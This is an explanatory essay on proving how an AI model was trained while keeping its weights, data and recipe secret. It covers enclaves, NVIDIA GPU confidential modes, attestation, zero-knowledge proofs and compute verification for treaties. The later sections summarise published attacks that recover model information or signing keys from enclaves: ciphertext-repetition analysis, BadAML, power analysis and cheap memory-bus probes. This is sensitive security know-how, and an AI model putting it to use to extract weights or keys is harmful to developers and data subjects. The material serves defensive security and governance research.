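# Keeping model weights and training data secret while proving how a model was trained

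## What has to stay secret in a training claim, and who might see it?

A training claim is an AI developer's statement about how it trained a model, such as how much computation the run used or which data it left out. Regulators may demand such statements, customers may pay for them, and states may one day exchange them under a treaty. Anyone who relies on a claim will want to check it. The simplest check would be for someone else to repeat the run, but the developer would have to hand over its data, code and finished model, and so give away most of what it spent its money on. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove a claim while the model and data stay with the developer.

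The developer, or "prover" in cryptography, trains the model, makes the claim and owns the secrets. The verifier, or "auditor" in some papers, checks the claim. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) considers how a government could check large training runs by a company or another government. Shavit lists what a verifier could establish: the total compute (the number of arithmetic operations), properties of the data (such as whether the text contains code for cyberattacks), the settings of the run, and the finished model's test scores. The check must not carry a high risk of leaking the developer's data, settings or weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

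Training claims vary in strength. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a strong one for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The provider claims that it started from weights the client already trusts, ran a stated number of steps on a stated dataset with stated settings, and arrived at a particular checkpoint (the weights saved at one moment of training). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a much weaker claim, that a fixed checkpoint reaches a certain score on test sequences the auditor picks afterwards, so the proof doesn't show how much compute was used or which data was excluded.

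### A 7-billion-parameter example

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 7 billion weights (parameters). At 16 bits per weight, the finished model takes up 14 GB. The training text is 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) long and includes medical text and text licensed from publishers. The developer rents its GPUs, the chips that do the training, from a cloud company.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the example run needs 6 x 7e9 x 2e12, or about 8.4e22 operations. Shavit credits one Nvidia H100 GPU with 1e15 operations per second. At that rate, which real runs do not sustain, 256 of them would need about four days. The run is small by current standards, at about a quarter of Shavit's figure for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), an essay on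 protected hardware, reports that a treaty proposal from MIRI, an AI safety institute, has a strict threshold of 1e24 operations, about twelve times the example's total.

The developer makes two claims about this run: it stayed under a compute limit, and it left out a named dataset.

### The secrets

What the developer has to protect falls into five kinds, and they differ in how much has to leak before the leak does harm.

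The weights are the most obvious secret. RAND, the American research institute, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation in its report on securing them, because a thief can directly use everything that went into the model, with almost no limit on abuse. The developer's filters and usage rules stay on its own servers, so they don't restrict the thief. No one can recall stolen weights either, because, as Shavit points out, a thief can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that a frontier model's weights are hard to smuggle out unnoticed because they run to terabytes. The 14 GB model lacks that protection. A one-gigabit connection can transfer it in about two minutes, and a thief who accepts some loss of quality can shrink it to 4 bits per weight, or 3.5 GB.

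At two bytes per token, the training text takes up 4 TB, nearly three hundred times as much as the weights, so stealing all of it is harder. But leaking a single medical record can harm a patient, and leaking a passage of licensed text can put the developer in breach of contract. Even if no text leaks, learning that someone's record was in a cancer clinic's collection reveals something about that person. The developer also cannot decide alone what to disclose, because hospitals and publishers set their own terms. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, that health-privacy rules such as the American HIPAA restrict the sharing of patient records so tightly that hospitals that want to train a model together may not know where they can run the training. Models can also memorise training examples, as Liang and colleagues note, so someone who steals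 the weights may get some of the records too.

The architecture is the model's layout: the number, type and size of its layers. Developers give up this secret most readily, and many proof systems require them to. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), for example, both sides know which artificial neurons connect to which, and only the weights and the values passing through the network are secret. The auditor in Liang and colleagues' work also knows the architecture. Allen and colleagues object that a layout may contain proprietary ideas. Methods for hiding it exist, but they typically make proofs take more computation. For a 7-billion-weight model of a standard design, revealing the layout probably gives away little by itself, but it can help reveal other secrets. If the developer publishes the exact compute used, a verifier who knows the number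 of weights can calculate that the model was trained on 2 trillion tokens. A claim that the run used less than 1e24 operations would reveal only an upper bound of about 24 trillion tokens.

The training recipe covers the rest of the know-how: the settings of the run, the mixture and order of the data, the filters that cleaned it, and the code. A competitor who learns the recipe still needs chips and data but can skip the failed experiments. A useful trick may fit in one sentence, so size doesn't protect the recipe from theft. RAND calls such knowledge "algorithmic insights" and treats securing it as a separate problem from securing the weights, and a harder one, because it is scattered across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. A proof of training can hide a learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights) from a verifier, but it can't prevent an engineer who changes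 jobs from taking the recipe along.

Training also produces intermediate values that need protection because simple arithmetic can help recover the other secrets from them. Activations are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Gradients are the corrections that training computes for the weights after each batch of data, and the optimizer state is a running record of past corrections. A typical layer multiplies its input by its weights, so an observer who records enough inputs and outputs can solve for the weights. The gradient of such a layer, for a single input, consists of scaled copies of that input, which can help the observer recover the data. With the plainest training method, even two checkpoints one step apart reveal the gradient, because their difference is the gradient times the learning rate. Real runs average over many examples and use more elaborate updates, which makes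 recovery harder but doesn't guarantee that nothing is recoverable. Designers of proofs therefore treat these values as secrets. Liang and colleagues hide the activations, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hides gradients and optimizer states along with the training examples.

### The parties and their access

The operator runs the machines. In the example, it is the cloud company, and by default it can see more than anyone else. Cloud machines normally run a hypervisor, the program that divides one computer among several customers. Gloria Z explains that in a standard set-up the hypervisor can read each customer's memory. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes how a rogue administrator with full privileges can inspect raw memory and extract model weights.

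Some operators would rather not have this power. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes how CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre, serves institutions whose data it must not see by giving them encrypted storage to which only they hold the keys. This protects data on disk, but an ordinary GPU trains on decrypted data, which sits in memory that the operator controls during training.

The verifier, by contrast, sees only what the developer sends, but may study it for as long as it likes. Liang and colleagues assume what cryptographers call a semi-honest auditor, one that follows the procedure and reports the result honestly but may try to work out the weights, activations or training text from the messages it receives. This seems a fair assumption for a commercial auditor with a reputation to lose.

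It is much less fair for a rival state, which the literature on data-centre security treats mainly as a thief. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists weights, proprietary algorithms and training data as the assets at stake, and capable states and insiders as the threats to them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) designs whole facilities with the most advanced state attackers in mind.

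The public includes competitors, patients, and authors who suspect that the developer used their books. It has the least access but the most time to attack a proof, because anyone can keep a copy for years after the developer publishes it.

| Setting | Who might see the secrets | What it sees by default | Its access | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rented machines | Operator | Everything in ordinary memory: weights, data, code, intermediate values | Physical and administrative | Payment for the service; a dishonest employee may want the weights or the data |
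| Check by a regulator, customer or auditor | Verifier | The claim and whatever the developer submits | Protocol messages and the results of agreed tests | To know whether the claim is true; perhaps also the weights or the data |
| Check under a treaty | Rival state | The developer's declarations and what its own spies collect | Protocol messages; inspections in some designs; possibly influence over chip makers or operators | Evidence of a violation; the weights and the recipe |
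| Publication | Public | Published claims and proofs, and the model's answers if the developer offers access | Published results | Assurance; to learn whether a certain text or person was in the data; a cheap copy of the model |

One party can occupy two rows, which gives it the access listed in both. The clearest example is a rival state acting as verifier. A treaty entitles it to protocol messages, and its intelligence services may supply what the messages leave out, so the developer has to assume that the verifier also wants its model. Gloria Z adds that the parties to a treaty may be the same entity or may collude, whereas a commercial customer worries mainly about a dishonest operator. A developer can also be its own operator. If it runs its own data centre, it doesn't have to protect its secrets from a cloud company, but the verifier must then trust evidence from machines controlled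 by the party it is examining.

### The protective tools

Two families of tools protect the secrets, one built into chips and one purely mathematical.

An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. In the common design, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips, so the hypervisor manages the memory but can access only encrypted data. The developer in the example could rent machines with enclaves and train inside them.

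The developer would first want to know what software is running in the enclave. The hardware takes a measurement, which is a hash of the software loaded there. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. An attestation is a report of the measurement, signed with a key that the chip's maker has certified. The developer can demand an attestation before releasing the keys to its medical text, and the verifier can use one to learn which training program ran. Secrecy depends on this check because, as Gloria Z stresses, a program that sends its data to another server destroys confidentiality even if nobody breaks the encryption.

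Enclaves can also leak secrets through side channels, which are unintended signals, such as timing, memory traffic or power draw, that depend on secret values. An operator who cannot read a memory cell may still see when the program reads it.

The basic mathematical tool is the commitment, a short value that fixes data without publishing them. A commitment is binding if the developer cannot later produce different data that match it, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the data. A commitment can be binding without being hiding. For example, a plain hash of a short medical record binds the developer to that record, but anyone who guesses the record can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the two hashes.

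A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The secret values used to make the proof are called the witness. In the example, these are the weights, the training text and the intermediate values. The public statement contains everything the verifier must know to check the proof. Here that would include commitments to the weights and the data, the compute limit, some description of the excluded dataset and, in most systems, the architecture.

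The guarantee covers only the witness, and the public statement may itself be revealing. Liang and colleagues offer a check in which the auditor chooses one sequence of text and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Unusually good prediction suggests that the model memorised the sequence in training. Even when the proof is flawless, the auditor learns something about the data from the score, which it is entitled to see.

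According to Allen and colleagues, enclaves require trust in the hardware maker and the absence of side-channel attacks, whereas zero-knowledge proofs rely on the hardness of mathematical problems. Enclaves slow computation much less. The survey gives a slowdown of under 7% for running a model of 8 billion weights, about the size of the one in the example, though that figure is for answering queries, not training. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a system that proves training step by step, needs about 15 minutes per step on a much smaller image-recognition network. The computation a proof needs affects secrecy as well as the budget, because whoever computes the proof must hold the whole witness unencrypted, and a developer that rents GPUs for training may well have to rent machines for the proof too.

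## What does an enclave hide from the machine's operator and from the verifier?

An enclave hides a training run's weights, data, code and intermediate values from the machine's operator, but not their sizes or when they move. It also hides nearly everything from a verifier, including much of what the verifier would need to believe a claim about how the model was trained. Most training computation happens on GPUs, so the protection has to cover the main processor, the GPUs and the connections between them, and its strength varies among them.

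### One weight's path through the server

Suppose the example run stops halfway and the developer restarts it from a checkpoint, a 14 GB file stored encrypted on the cloud company's disk. The operator can copy the file but cannot read it without the key. The developer has to set up this encryption itself. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, note that Intel's TDX does not protect the file system automatically. TDX and its AMD counterpart, SEV-SNP, are the usual processor enclaves for this work, and they turn a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, into an enclave.

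Before it releases the key, the developer checks attestations from both the processor and the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's H100, describes how the GPU's attestation works. NVIDIA burns a unique key into each chip at the factory. The chip combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key, which it uses to sign a report containing 64 measurement records. The verification software uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The developer therefore relies on NVIDIA both to make the chip and to specify what an untampered chip's measurements should be.

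If the attestations pass, the developer sends the key and the processor decrypts the checkpoint. The weight is then in plaintext inside the processor chip. Main memory holds only ciphertext, made with a key unique to this virtual machine, so even someone probing the memory connection can't read the weight. Software inside the virtual machine, including the operating system, can still read it. Chrapek and colleagues compare TDX with SGX, an Intel design that isolates a single program. SGX requires trust in far less code, but they found it considerably harder to work with.

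The weight next has to reach the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices. The GPU cannot normally read the enclave's memory, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a "bounce buffer", ordinary memory that the operator can also read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it on the chip, using keys agreed with the driver at start-up. A value that changes with every message makes two identical messages look different in transit, according to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). An operator who records the traffic learns its size and timing.

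The weight is plaintext again inside the GPU, because the GPU can only compute on unencrypted data. A firewall stops the rest of the server from reading the region of GPU memory that holds it. The firewall also covers most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage cells through which software manages the chip. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all 4.2 million register positions from outside. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned some other value, and NVIDIA has not published what most registers do.

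Developers usually spread a large run over several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast direct connection. Depending on how the developer divides the work, this data may be activations, gradients or the weights themselves. When the program saves the next checkpoint, the weights return by the same route, and the enclave encrypts them before writing them to disk.

### Releasing the key

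All of this protection depends on controlling who gets the key, since anyone who has it can decrypt the checkpoint on an ordinary machine. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in enclaves, published an open standard for releasing the key, called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for AI companies whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure, but a developer that rents machines for training also has to protect its weights on machines someone else controls.

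Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how a program in an enclave obtains the decryption key. The program asks a key broker, the server that controls the key, for a single-use challenge. The attestation must tie this challenge to the measurement of the program and a transport key for this launch. The challenge prevents an operator from presenting an old attestation. The broker checks the certificates, the signatures, whether anything has been revoked and whether the evidence is fresh, then encrypts the decryption key so that only the attested program can open it. If the machine doesn't meet the conditions signed by the owner of the weights, the broker withholds the key. The developer would have to run the broker itself or entrust it to someone else, because an operator who controlled the broker could give itself the key.

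OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on Intel and AMD servers in two commercial clouds. The 91 cases in the public test suite check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary process, with a placeholder key. Passing all 91 tests therefore shows that the software follows the protocol, but a developer still has to test the machine they plan to use. The tests also don't help if an attacker has extracted a signing key from a genuine chip, because signatures made with that key are valid, as Help Net Security points out.

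### Hopper and Blackwell

NVIDIA's GPU generations differ in how much of the weights' path they encrypt. Chrapek and colleagues write that the H100, from the Hopper generation, encrypts neither its memory nor its NVLink traffic, and that the next generation, Blackwell (the B100, B200 and B300), encrypts both. They tested only an H100, so their claim about Blackwell doesn't come from their own measurements.

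NVIDIA's documents confirm the part about NVLink. According to the white paper, eight Hopper GPUs can serve one enclave, but data crosses the links between them unencrypted. On Blackwell the links are encrypted, for up to eight GPUs. However, release notes from NVIDIA (2025), dated the same month as the white paper, still limited confidential mode on the B200 to one GPU per virtual machine. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user later reports that eight B200s work together with encrypted links under a newer driver. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that with confidential mode on, the links carried roughly 10 to 18% less data per second, and a small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds, up from 3.7. One would expect such a slowdown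 if the hardware encrypts everything that crosses the links, but it doesn't prove that the encryption is sound.

The evidence that Blackwell encrypts its memory is much weaker. The white paper never says so plainly. It mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which may refer only to data moving in and out of them. The release notes say that the RTX PRO 6000, another Blackwell card, encrypts traffic to its external memory chips, but they don't say this about the B200. Asad and Grunseid state that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their own list of where encryption happens omits memory, and they say they did not audit any security property. Until NVIDIA documents this, it is safer for a developer to assume that the B200's memory, like the H100's, holds plaintext behind a firewall.

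A dishonest technician probably couldn't exploit this gap, but a rival state with its own chip laboratories might. These GPUs carry their main memory in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe tiny connections without destroying the chip. Gu and colleagues consider this technically hard and very likely to ruin the hardware, and NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its confidential mode is meant to stop. Hopper's NVLink runs outside the package and is presumably easier to tap, which makes it the more serious weakness for a run that needs many GPUs.

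### What the protection costs in speed

Most published measurements concern inference, or running a finished model to answer queries. Chrapek and colleagues measured it on a rented H100. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) also used one H100 but made it switch constantly between three models. NVIDIA has published its own inference figures for the B300. Only Asad and Grunseid measured training. They work at Confidential.ai, so they are independent of NVIDIA but may have a commercial interest in enclaves.

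| Measured by | Hardware | Model and workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2 7B, inference | 4–8% lower throughput |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, inference with constant swapping | About 31–41% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, inference, unmodified software | 34–39% lower throughput |
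| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), inference, tuned software | About 3% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | In-house 41-billion-weight model, training in 16-bit numbers | 13% longer steps |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same model, training in 8-bit numbers | 24% longer steps |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | In-house mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights, training | 11% longer steps |
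| NVIDIA's own figures: NVIDIA | HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, inference | 1.0–7.5% lower throughput |

The high overheads measured for inference have causes that hardly affect training. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues repeatedly loaded models through the encrypted PCIe connection, whereas a training run loads its checkpoint once. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on that connection, so loading the example's checkpoint would take about a second and a half. The loss of more than a third on Qwen3-8B occurred because the serving software waited for an encrypted copy after every token, and a software patch removes nearly all of that delay.

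Training, by contrast, is slower because the GPUs have to combine their results at every step, and all of that traffic crosses the encrypted NVLink. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire slowdown to this traffic and found the arithmetic itself unaffected, whereas Chrapek and colleagues had expected transfers between processor and GPU to slow training. Asad and Grunseid's 24% figure may not represent a well-tuned run, because on their machine 8-bit training, which is meant to be faster, was slower than 16-bit training even without confidential mode.

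A 13% slowdown would add about half a day to the example's four-day run. But that figure comes from a single server with eight GPUs, and the example uses 256.

### When the run spans many servers

At eight GPUs per server, the example run occupies 32 servers, and each server's enclave ends at the network card. The hardware does not encrypt traffic between servers, so the developer's software has to do it with a separate network protocol. If the developer forgets this step, the gradients cross the operator's network unencrypted. Before two servers exchange keys, each also needs to check the other's attestation, because otherwise the operator could add its own machine to the run.

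Encryption between servers can slow data transfer far more than encryption within one. In an ordinary cluster, the network card reads GPU memory directly, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA's release notes list it as incompatible with confidential mode. The data must instead go from the GPU through the bounce buffer to the processor's enclave, across the network to the other server's enclave, and through its bounce buffer to its GPU. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second for this route on H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second without confidential mode, and add that encrypting the network traffic can itself add up to 90% overhead.

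By a rough calculation, this could add about 25 days to the example run. The gradients for 7 billion weights, at 16 bits each, come to 14 GB. Sending them once takes 0.35 seconds at 40 GB per second and 4.7 seconds at 3 GB per second, and the run has 500,000 steps if each step covers 4 million tokens. Engineers can reduce the delay by sending gradients while the GPUs compute, by compressing them, or by exchanging them less often. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure traffic between servers, so the 11 to 13% they found for training can't be applied to a run of this size.

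A newer PCIe standard, TDISP, may help by letting an enclave admit a GPU or network card as a trusted device. This would make the bounce buffer unnecessary, but Asad and Grunseid report that their system did not yet support it. Enclaves are also getting larger, which may help too. NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* says the next generation, Vera Rubin, will protect 72 GPUs and 36 processors as one unit. The example run would still need four such units connected by a network.

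### What a hash tells the verifier

A verifier outside the enclave receives an attestation and whatever output the developer's program produces. The attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded software with a certain hash, but it reveals nothing about the weights or the data. The verifier has to know which software that hash stands for. NVIDIA supplies the reference values for the GPU's firmware, but nobody supplies them for a developer's private training program.

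Suppose the enclave outputs a statement that the run used 8.4e22 operations and left out the named dataset. A program that counted the operations and checked every file could produce this statement, but so could a program that only prints it. The verifier cannot tell from the hash alone which kind of program ran. The hash also covers only the software that the hardware measures at launch. A settings file that the program reads later can change what the program does without changing the hash, and the verifier will miss this unless the program also measures that file and reports the result.

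The verifier could ask for the source code, but the code contains much of the training recipe. The developer would then be revealing to the verifier what the enclave hides from the operator. A commercial auditor might sign a confidentiality agreement, but an agreement with a rival state would give the developer little comfort, and the disclosure could not be undone.

Reproducible builds solve part of the problem. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code gets the same program, byte for byte. An inspector can then read the source, compile it and compare the resulting hash with the one in the attestation, without trusting the developer's compiled version. OPAQUE claims this property for its key-release software, where two independent builds matched across 5,948 files. Somebody still has to read the source, but it needn't be every verifier. The developer could show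 the code to one inspector on its own premises, and the inspector could publish only the approved hash. Only one outsider would then see the code, but all the verifiers would have to trust that inspector, and two rival states may struggle to agree on one.

Another approach is to split the software into a small public wrapper and private material that the wrapper handles as data. The enclave starts the wrapper, so the attestation covers it, and the wrapper then decrypts the weights, training text and settings inside the enclave. The example model has a standard design, so its wrapper could contain an ordinary public training loop, while the learning rate and the order of the data remain private. The wrapper could also compare each file with the excluded dataset and output only the result. Keeping the public program short also helps the developer make sure that the output reveals only what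 it agreed to disclose.

This works less well for a developer whose secrets lie in the training code. The wrapper would have to run that code in a sandbox, a confined area without network access, and could report only what it observes from outside. That may be enough to show that a run stayed under a compute limit. The wrapper could count the GPUs, time the run and assume that every GPU worked at full speed. At Shavit's rate of 1e15 operations per second, 256 GPUs can perform at most 2.2e23 operations in ten days, well below a threshold of 1e24, whatever the private code does. A claim about how the private code filtered its data is harder to prove, because the verifier can't confirm it without learning something about the filter.

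### What stays visible by design

Even when the enclave works as intended, the operator can learn some information because it still runs the machine. Through the hypervisor, it can see the pattern of memory accesses, when the processor sends work to the GPU, and how much data passes between the two.

NVIDIA's confidential mode closes some of these channels by switching off the GPU's performance counters and restricting its fine-grained timers, both of which could reveal what a program is doing. A developer mode turns the counters back on, but a GPU in that mode fails the attestation check, so an operator can't use it unnoticed. But Gu and colleagues intercepted the commands that the driver sends to the H100's control processor and found that the contents were encrypted while most of the accompanying bookkeeping data was readable, which lets the operator follow each command's progress. They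 also found that large transfers on this path take measurably longer than small ones, so timing reveals something about size. They recommend encrypting the bookkeeping data and either making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

Sizes alone can reveal a good deal about a training run. A 14 GB checkpoint suggests 7 billion weights at 16 bits each, and the volume of gradients sent over the network suggests the same number. The operator also knows how many GPUs the developer rented and for how long, and may be able to estimate how busy they were from their power draw. From this it can estimate the total compute and, using the number of weights, roughly how much text the model was trained on. The developer can disguise the sizes by padding its files and messages. To disguise the length of the run, it would have to keep paying for the GPUs and keep them busy after training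 had finished.

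## How do weights and data leak out of an enclave?

Researchers have used software on the same host, readings of power and heat, or a probe on the server's memory to recover part of what an enclave computes. They have imitated small networks and worked out the layout of others, but none of the attacks below copied the weights of a large language model out of an enclave. Signing keys leak much more easily, and an attacker who steals the right one can get the developer to send the key that decrypts the weights.

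### Why encrypted memory shows repetition

Many of these attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. Intel's SGX originally ran on desktop processors, where it mixed a changing counter into the encryption so that the same data looked different each time the processor wrote it. Counters take up space and time, and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) puts the limit of that design at 512 MB of protected memory, too little for the example's 14 GB of weights. Server processors protect up to 1 TB by using deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

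Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, give the formula. To store a value v at an address a, the processor computes a mask m from the address and then the ciphertext

c = P(v ⊕ m) ⊕ m

Here P is encryption with a secret key, and ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. The formula doesn't depend on time, so an operator who can't decrypt c can still compare it with an earlier copy to tell whether v has changed. The operator can't compare values at two different addresses this way, because each address has its own mask.

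A small example shows what this could reveal about training. It is reasoning from the mechanism, not an attack that anyone has reported. The processor encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and one block holds eight 16-bit weights. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the example model in main memory, freezes some layers and trains the others, and the program writes every weight back after each step. The operator would see something like this, with invented ciphertexts:

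| After step | Block from a frozen layer | Block from a trained layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5c e1 ... 07 | 93 4a ... d8 |
| 1 | 5c e1 ... 07 | 1f b6 ... 22 |
| 2 | 5c e1 ... 07 | e0 7d ... 95 |

The eight frozen weights keep their values, so their ciphertext stays the same. In the trained block, changing a single bit of one weight scrambles all 16 bytes, so the operator learns only that something in the block changed. The model has 875 million of these 16-byte blocks, and comparing them over many steps would show which layers the developer froze, which is part of the training recipe. A trained block can also stay the same for one step, because rounding can erase a very small correction to a 16-bit number, so a single step can't prove that a block is frozen. But rounding is unlikely to erase all eight corrections at every step for thousands of steps.

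The operator still wouldn't know the weights, because a block can hold 2^128 different values and the operator can't encrypt trial values for comparison. Deterministic encryption is much more dangerous when a block can hold only a few values. An observer who has seen the ciphertext of each value can compile a dictionary and use it to look up later ciphertexts, which is how Intel describes one of the attacks on SGX. Cryptographic software often processes a key a few bits at a time, so each step has few possible results.

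The example also applies only to the processor's main memory. In a GPU run, the weights are nearly always in the GPU's own memory, and the encrypted messages that carry them there never repeat. But main memory still holds the training text while the processor prepares it, the checkpoints on their way to disk, and the keys to both.

### Software on the same host

On AMD's SEV enclaves, the hypervisor has been able to read ciphertext directly. Yuan and colleagues used this to build a working substitute for a model without recovering its exact weights. The weights don't change while a finished model runs, so their attack looks for repeated ciphertext in the intermediate results instead. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. As a result, a zero often overwrites another zero at the same address, in a pattern that depends on the weights.

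Researchers trained a separate network to turn the pattern of repetitions from one execution into weights for a substitute model. Training took about seven and a half hours on one consumer GPU. The attacker needs to know only what kind of input the victim's model takes and whether it sorts inputs into classes or predicts a number, and doesn't have to query the model or know its layout. On tasks with two possible answers, the substitutes were right 77 to 97% of the time, compared with 90 to 98% for the originals. With ten classes of images, a single simple substitute was right 68 to 73% of the time, but a majority vote of 21 of them was right 91 to 94% of the time.

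The substitutes also leaked information about the training data. Yuan and colleagues used them to guess whether the original had been trained on a given chest X-ray. Their guesses were correct about 60% of the time, compared with about 72% when they used the original's weights and 50% for random guessing.

These attacks targeted small networks for images and share prices and the attention layers of a vision transformer, not anything close to a 7-billion-weight language model. For the small networks, Yuan and colleagues simulated collecting the ciphertexts because the existing tool didn't work with AMD's current firmware. Their method also splits a task into a yes-or-no question for each possible answer. That works for ten kinds of image, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

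In *CIPHERSTEAL* (2025), the same group used similar patterns to recover the inputs that users submit to a finished model. During training, the inputs are the training data, so a comparable attack on a training run would threaten the medical text.

Timing can reveal a model's architecture. In *DNN Latency Sequencing*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) interrupted an SGX enclave after almost every instruction and measured how long each instruction took. Different types of layer call different functions, which leave recognisable sequences of timings. With three common software libraries, they recovered architectures with 93.6 to 97.3% accuracy. The attacker has to know which library the model uses and be able to run the model repeatedly. The attack does little harm to a developer who has already published the architecture, but Park and colleagues note that an attacker usually needs the architecture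 before trying to extract the weights.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack on the weights themselves. Some activation functions, which a network applies to each layer's results, access different parts of memory depending on their input. An attacker who controls the inputs and watches these accesses can work out weights and biases (constants that a layer adds to its results) inside an SGX enclave. The paper compares its method with older attacks that need around 100 queries per parameter. The example model would need 700 billion queries at that rate, and 7 billion even at one query per weight.

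The hypervisor can also read counters that processors keep for tuning software, and a malicious hypervisor can use them to infer what a program is doing. AMD's SEV-SNP exposes as many as 228 of these counters, according to CounterSEVeillance, a study by Gast and colleagues cited in *Lost in the Pages* (2025). An ordinary neural network runs the same instructions whatever its weights are, so the counters probably reveal more about its layout than its weights. Code that handles keys or text can leak more, since the instructions it runs may depend on the secret. *Lost in the Pages* itself uses patterns of memory addresses to recover program code from an SEV-SNP enclave, which matters to a developer whose training code contains secret methods.

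A software attack called BadAML has no obvious limit on the size of the model it can steal. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain small programs for the guest's operating system to run. BadAML uses these programs to read and write the enclave's private memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses enclaves, reports that the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced the attack on AMD hardware. An operator who succeeded could copy the example's whole checkpoint while it was in main memory. The developer can prevent this by making sure that the attestation covers the tables and by checking them. Intel's TDX can include the tables in its measurements if the operator configures it correctly.

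### Power, heat and shared GPUs

Enclaves don't conceal how much power a chip draws or how warm it gets. *Energon* (2025) used the power and temperature of a GPU to infer the configuration of transformers, the type of network behind language models. It reached over 89% accuracy even with other programs running, but it didn't recover the weights.

Other GPU attacks depend on sharing hardware with the victim. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes how an attacker's program on the same GPU can measure delays as the chip switches between users to learn the types and order of a network's layers. *NVBleed* (2025) found side channels in the links between NVIDIA GPUs, and *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) found one in the host memory that several GPUs share. A large training run normally requires renting whole servers,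 which keeps other customers off them, but the operator still controls the host.

Power readings could in principle reveal the weights too, since a chip's consumption depends slightly on the numbers it processes. Earlier researchers extracted exact weights from GPUs through electromagnetic emissions, but they either recovered only a few from shallow layers or assumed they already knew the preceding weights. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) asked whether the method could recover a complete trained network. They simulated an attacker with noise-free readings. This attacker would need fewer than ten recordings to extract a key from AES, the standard cipher, but recovering exact weights could take more than 150,000, even for simple networks.

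Rounding is one reason. In a common 16-bit format, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125, so adding 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 gives 8 in both cases. If two candidate weights would contribute those amounts, the attacker can't tell them apart from the reading. Deeper layers are also harder because their values vary less from one input to the next, which gives the attacker less to compare.

An approximate copy is much easier to get, but the effort grows exponentially with the number of layers. Qaiss and colleagues needed 5,000 recordings for an eight-layer network and 20,000 for one with 11 layers. For ResNet-18, an image network with 21 layers by their count, 200,000 recordings were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million recordings. Language models have many more layers, so power analysis currently looks like a poor way to steal one.

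### Probes that steal keys

A signing key is only a few dozen bytes long, and programs use it in predictable ways. Chuang and colleagues extracted such keys with a probe between the processor and its DDR5 memory, the current generation for servers. Their set-up cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated around $170,000. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which the operator already does. The equipment can monitor only one of the server's memory channels, which is enough to extract a key but would make copying a large model cumbersome.

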